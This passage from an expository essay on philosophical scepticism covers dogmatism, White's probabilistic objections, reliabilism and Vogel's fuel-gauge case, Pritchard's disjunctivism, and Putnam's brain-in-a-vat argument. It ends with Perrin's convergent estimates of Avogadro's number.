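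Pryor turned Moore's remark into a theory called dogmatism. When it looks to the woman as if there is a tomato, she has some justification for believing that there is one, and this doesn't depend on her justification for believing anything else. She can lose this justification, for example by learning that the room is full of wax fruit, but she doesn't first need evidence that there is no wax fruit. Dogmatists therefore reject step 1. Pryor wants to show the rest of us which of the sceptic's premises we can give up, not to persuade the sceptic from premises the sceptic would accept.

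Critics reply that an appearance is evidence for something only given background information. In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright (2007) gives the example of a light that could be the setting moon or a parked car's headlight. Whether it is evidence for one or the other may depend on what the observer knows about the phases of the moon and the position of the bedroom. Wright thinks that Moore's experience likewise supports "Here is a hand" only if Moore is already entitled to accept that there is a material world. If so, Moore can't use the hand to show that there is one. A dogmatist can answer that the light doesn't look more like the moon than a headlight, whereas Moore's hand did look like a hand.

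Dogmatists face a harder case when an experience has an irrational cause. Suppose Jill's irrational fear that Jack is angry makes his face look angry to her. It seems wrong that this experience should justify her belief that he is angry. Michael Huemer, who holds a view like Pryor's, replies that Jill can only go by how Jack looks, so her belief is justified even if it isn't knowledge. This is plausible if she is unaware of her fear's effect, but it means that a person's own fear can produce the experience that justifies their belief.

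### Nine to one

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, objected that dogmatism conflicts with the rules of probability. According to these rules, someone who compares two hypotheses should multiply the odds she gave them beforehand by how much more probable one of them made her new evidence:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis ÷ probability of the evidence on the second)

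Suppose that before the woman opens her eyes she thinks it nine times as likely that there is a tomato in front of her in good light as that she is a brain in a vat and a computer is about to make her seem to see one. She opens her eyes and seems to see a tomato. Both hypotheses made this experience certain, so her odds are still 9 to 1. If she is entitled to think the vat unlikely, that entitlement can't come from what she has just seen.

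Looking can even give someone reason to be more confident that he is being fooled. The lecture notes *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) set out White's example. While Jack sleeps, experimenters draw one of three cards at random. Depending on the card, they replace his hands with perfect fakes, leave his hands alone, or remove them and leave the stumps. Jack wakes with his arms under the sheets and should be one-third confident that he has fake hands. He then lifts his arms and sees what look like hands. This rules out the third card, so his confidence that he has fake hands should rise to one half.

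His confidence that he has real hands rises at the same time, from one third to one half, so the experience does give him some evidence. But it can't raise that confidence above two thirds, which was his earlier confidence that he would not have fakes. The same limit applies to everyday illusions. In *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, a table is equally likely to be red or white, and the light has a one in three chance of being red. If a white table always looks red in red light, then seeing a red-looking table should raise a person's confidence that it is red from 50% to 75%. That confidence could not have risen above 83%, the person's earlier confidence that it was not a white table in red light. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, note that critics have also used such arguments against some reliabilists.

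Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, replies that White assumes the woman learns only that she seems to see a tomato. According to dogmatists, her experience also directly justifies her in believing that there is a tomato. If she therefore becomes 99% confident that there is one, her confidence that she is a brain in a vat and there is no tomato can be at most 1%. Miller shows that this breaks no rule of probability, so dogmatism is consistent. But a brain in a vat that followed the same policy would become just as confident, so it is hard to see why the woman's policy is a good one unless she was already entitled to think she was unlikely to be a brain in a vat.

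Wright accepts that we need such an entitlement and thinks we have it without evidence. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some propositions to hinges that must stay in place for a door to turn. Nobody can investigate anything without trusting some source of information, so we are entitled to take it for granted that our senses are reliable. This explains why the woman may begin with favourable odds. Critics object that the argument shows only that we can't get on without trusting our senses, and gives us no reason to think they are accurate.

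### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman also reject step 1, because they think a perceptual belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs and the believer has no special reason to doubt it. Jonathan Vogel argued that this makes knowledge too easy to get. His character Roxanne has a car with a reliable fuel gauge, and she believes whatever it reads, although she has never checked it. To find out whether it works, she looks at the gauge when it reads "full", comes to believe that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. She does the same when it reads "half". After ten readings, she has judged the gauge right every time and concludes that it is reliable.

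Every step is reliable, since her eyes read the dial correctly, the gauge is accurate, and ten successes out of ten are normally good evidence. Reliabilism seems to imply, then, that she now knows her gauge is reliable. But if the gauge always read a quarter of a tank too high, she would also have recorded ten successes. In White's terms, her perfect score was certain whether the gauge was accurate or faulty in this way, so it should not change the odds between the two. White describes a similar problem for dogmatists, in which someone tests her own colour vision by looking at cards and noting, "This card looks red, and it is red."

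Roxanne could instead check the gauge against a fuel pump. Her tank holds 50 litres and the gauge reads "half", so she fills the tank and sees how much the pump delivers. If the gauge is right, the pump will deliver 25 litres. If the gauge reads a quarter of a tank too high, the pump will deliver 37.5. She has to trust the pump, but this test could show that the gauge is wrong.

Stewart Cohen, an American epistemologist, considered the view that people must know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. Roxanne would then have to check her gauge against a pump, the pump against something else, and so on. Since people have only a limited number of sources, they would eventually come back to one they had already used. Under this requirement, they could never know anything.

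Reliabilists do better to restrict which methods can show that a source is reliable. They can say that Roxanne learned how much fuel she had but not that her gauge was reliable, because her method would not have exposed a bad one. Goldman suggested that human vision might pass such a test. We would notice if our eyes made random errors, because our beliefs would contradict one another, but we might not notice systematic errors.

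Reliabilism also faces two well-known counterexamples. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant with no reason to think he has this power, who suddenly comes to believe that the president is in New York. Even if his power is reliable, his belief seems unjustified. In the second example, a brain is moved into a vat overnight. Its perceptual beliefs are now mostly false, but it seems as reasonable in holding them as it was the day before. A reliabilist can say that the brain is blameless but has lost the connection with the truth that knowledge requires. That distinction is sensible, but many people would still call the brain's beliefs "justified" because it is reasonable in holding them.

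If reliabilism is true, people whose senses are reliable know a great deal about the world, even though they can't show a sceptic that their senses are reliable. The sceptic hasn't shown that their senses are unreliable, and so hasn't shown that they lack knowledge.

### Seeing as a reason

McDowell thought that a woman who sees a tomato can have better evidence than someone who hallucinates one. Duncan Pritchard developed this idea in *Epistemological Disjunctivism* (2012). In favourable conditions, the woman's reason for believing that there is a tomato is that she sees that there is one. Nobody can see that there is a tomato unless there is, so this reason guarantees that her belief is true. A brain in a vat has only the weaker reason that it seems to see a tomato. Unlike a reliabilist, Pritchard holds that the woman can tell by reflection what her reason is. One can accept his view without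 accepting the naive realist claim that the tomato is part of her experience.

Critics object that she could then work out that there is a tomato in front of her without looking. She knows by reflection that she sees that there is one, and it follows that there is one. Pritchard answers that she has this reason only because she has looked, so reflection doesn't replace perception. The answer seems right, but she still can't tell her situation from that of the brain in the vat by attending to her experience.

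Pritchard replies that people often know which of two things is in front of them even when they can't tell the two apart by looking. In Dretske's example, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra but couldn't tell it from a mule cleverly painted with stripes. She still has reason to think it is a zebra, because zoos have little to gain from such a fraud. But the visitor learned about zoos by perception, so this kind of reason can't be used to rule out being in the vat. The woman's only reason to think she isn't in the vat is that she sees the tomato, and she has that reason only if she isn't in the vat.

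### Could a brain in a vat think that it was one?

Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* that we can rule out being brains in a vat by considering what our words mean. He imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. Likewise, words and mental images need some connection with things to refer to them, and how they look or sound is not enough.

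Putnam then supposed that all of us have always been brains in vats:

1. We have then never had any contact with a real vat, and our word "vat" refers at most to whatever in the computer produces our experiences of vats.
2. So when we say "We are brains in vats", we do not mean that we are in real vats. We say something about the simulation, and it is false, because we are not the simulated brains in it.
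3. If we are not brains in vats, the sentence "We are brains in vats" is false as well.
4. So the sentence is false either way.

Like Davidson's argument, this one works only for lifelong brains in vats, and even then it is unclear what we learn. To move from "The sentence is false" to "We are not in a vat", I have to know that my word "vat" refers to vats. Defenders reply that anyone can say this about her own language, whatever her situation. Thomas Nagel objected that if Putnam is right, a brain in a vat cannot have the true thought that it is in one, though outsiders can. The sceptic can then worry that we are in a similar situation that we lack the words to describe. Chalmers answers that the brain's beliefs about its own world would be mostly true, but his answer depends on his view that a tomato is whatever plays a tomato's role.

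### Which reply philosophers prefer

In its 2020 survey, PhilPapers asked philosophers which response to scepticism about the external world is strongest. The 931 who answered could choose more than one.

| Response | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Trusting the senses is reasonable because we can't do without them | 23% |
| Abductive | A real world best explains our experience | 22% |
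| Epistemic externalist | Reliable senses give knowledge even if nobody can show that they are reliable | 19% |
| Dogmatist | Appearances justify beliefs unless there is reason for doubt | 13% |
| Contextualist | "Know" has stricter standards in a discussion of scepticism than in a kitchen | 11% |
| Semantic externalist | What our words mean depends on our surroundings, as Putnam argued | 8% |
| Other | | 27% |

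Few philosophers are sceptics, but no reply to scepticism has the support of even a quarter of survey respondents. Moore thought it more certain that he had a hand than that any premise of a sceptic's argument was true, so he could reject the argument before he knew which premise was wrong. Philosophers often reason this way about paradoxes, and it is reasonable here too, though it doesn't explain where the sceptic goes wrong.

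The most popular reply to the sceptic also concedes the most. In 1993 Alston argued that there is no alternative to the ways of forming beliefs that are firmly rooted in our lives, because we can't stop believing things altogether and would have no better case for any new method. But sceptics can accept that it is practical to trust our eyes and still deny that we have reason to think our eyes are accurate. Alston had given up the argument by 2005. Contextualists concede something too, since they agree that the woman doesn't "know" about the tomato by the sceptic's strict standards.

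### Checks that could fail

Roxanne learns something at the pump because the pump could have contradicted the gauge. People can check one sense against another in the same way. A straight stick looks bent in water, and touch could confirm the bend, but someone who runs a hand along the stick feels none.

Instruments extend such checks to things that no human can see. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and put thermometers in the different colours. A thermometer just beyond the red end, where he could see no light, also warmed up. He had discovered infrared radiation. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the example of a tiny grid to argue that instruments don't just invent what they show. Technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until nobody can see the letters, and make a metal copy. Several kinds of microscope,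 which work in different ways, show the same letters, and people already know what should be there because they made the grid.

The French physicist Jean Perrin applied the same strategy to molecules, whose existence some scientists still doubted in the early 1900s. He wanted to find how many molecules are in a mole, which for oxygen is 32 grams. In one experiment he made tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, and watched them through a microscope as they floated in water. For every 100 grains near the bottom, he counted 47 at 30 micrometres higher up, 23 at 60 and 12 at 90, so the number halved about every 30 micrometres.

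If water consists of molecules, they will jostle grains suspended in it and keep them from settling, and the grains will thin out with height as air does. Perrin's grains halved in number about every 30 micrometres. An atmosphere of pure oxygen at room temperature would halve in density about every 5.4 kilometres, which is 180 million times as far, so a grain should weigh about 180 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Perrin's grains weighed about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams each, after allowing for buoyancy. That gives about 4.6 × 10⁻²³ grams for an oxygen molecule, and about 7 × 10²³ molecules in 32 grams of oxygen.

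In *Les Atomes* (1913) Perrin listed 13 estimates from very different kinds of evidence. The table gives eight of them.

| Evidence | Molecules in a mole (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| How strongly gases resist flowing | 6.2 |
| How grains thin out with height | 6.83 |
| How far grains wander in a given time | 6.88 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 7.5 |
| The blue of the sky | 6.0 |
| The spectrum of light from hot bodies | 6.4 |
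| Electric charges on tiny spheres in a gas | 6.8 |
| Helium that radium gives off | 6.4 |

All 13 values lie between 6.0 and 7.5, and today's value is 6.022. If there were no molecules, it would be very surprising for the colour of the sky and the decay of radium to give nearly the same number. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who thinks scientists need not believe in unobservable things, objected in 2009 that each method takes molecules for granted to calculate the number. That is true, but the assumption does not make the results agree, because each experiment could still have given a number a hundred times too large.

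Agreement of this kind is good evidence as long as the methods do not share their mistakes, as when the witnesses each named the same burglar without having spoken to one another. Perrin and the other experimenters used their eyes every time, but a fault in human sight would not easily explain the agreement. Miscounting grains by a tenth would not make someone misjudge the brightness of the sky or the volume of helium in a tube. To produce the 13 results, a fault would have to distort each one by exactly the amount needed to match what we would expect if molecules existed.

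A computer that simulated a world with molecules would produce the same agreement among Perrin's thirteen methods of measuring Avogadro's number. His results are therefore strong evidence for molecules over careless counting, faulty microscopes or coincidence, but they do not change the odds between real molecules and a perfect simulation of them. A fourteenth method would not change those odds either, since it would give about 6 × 10²³ in both cases.
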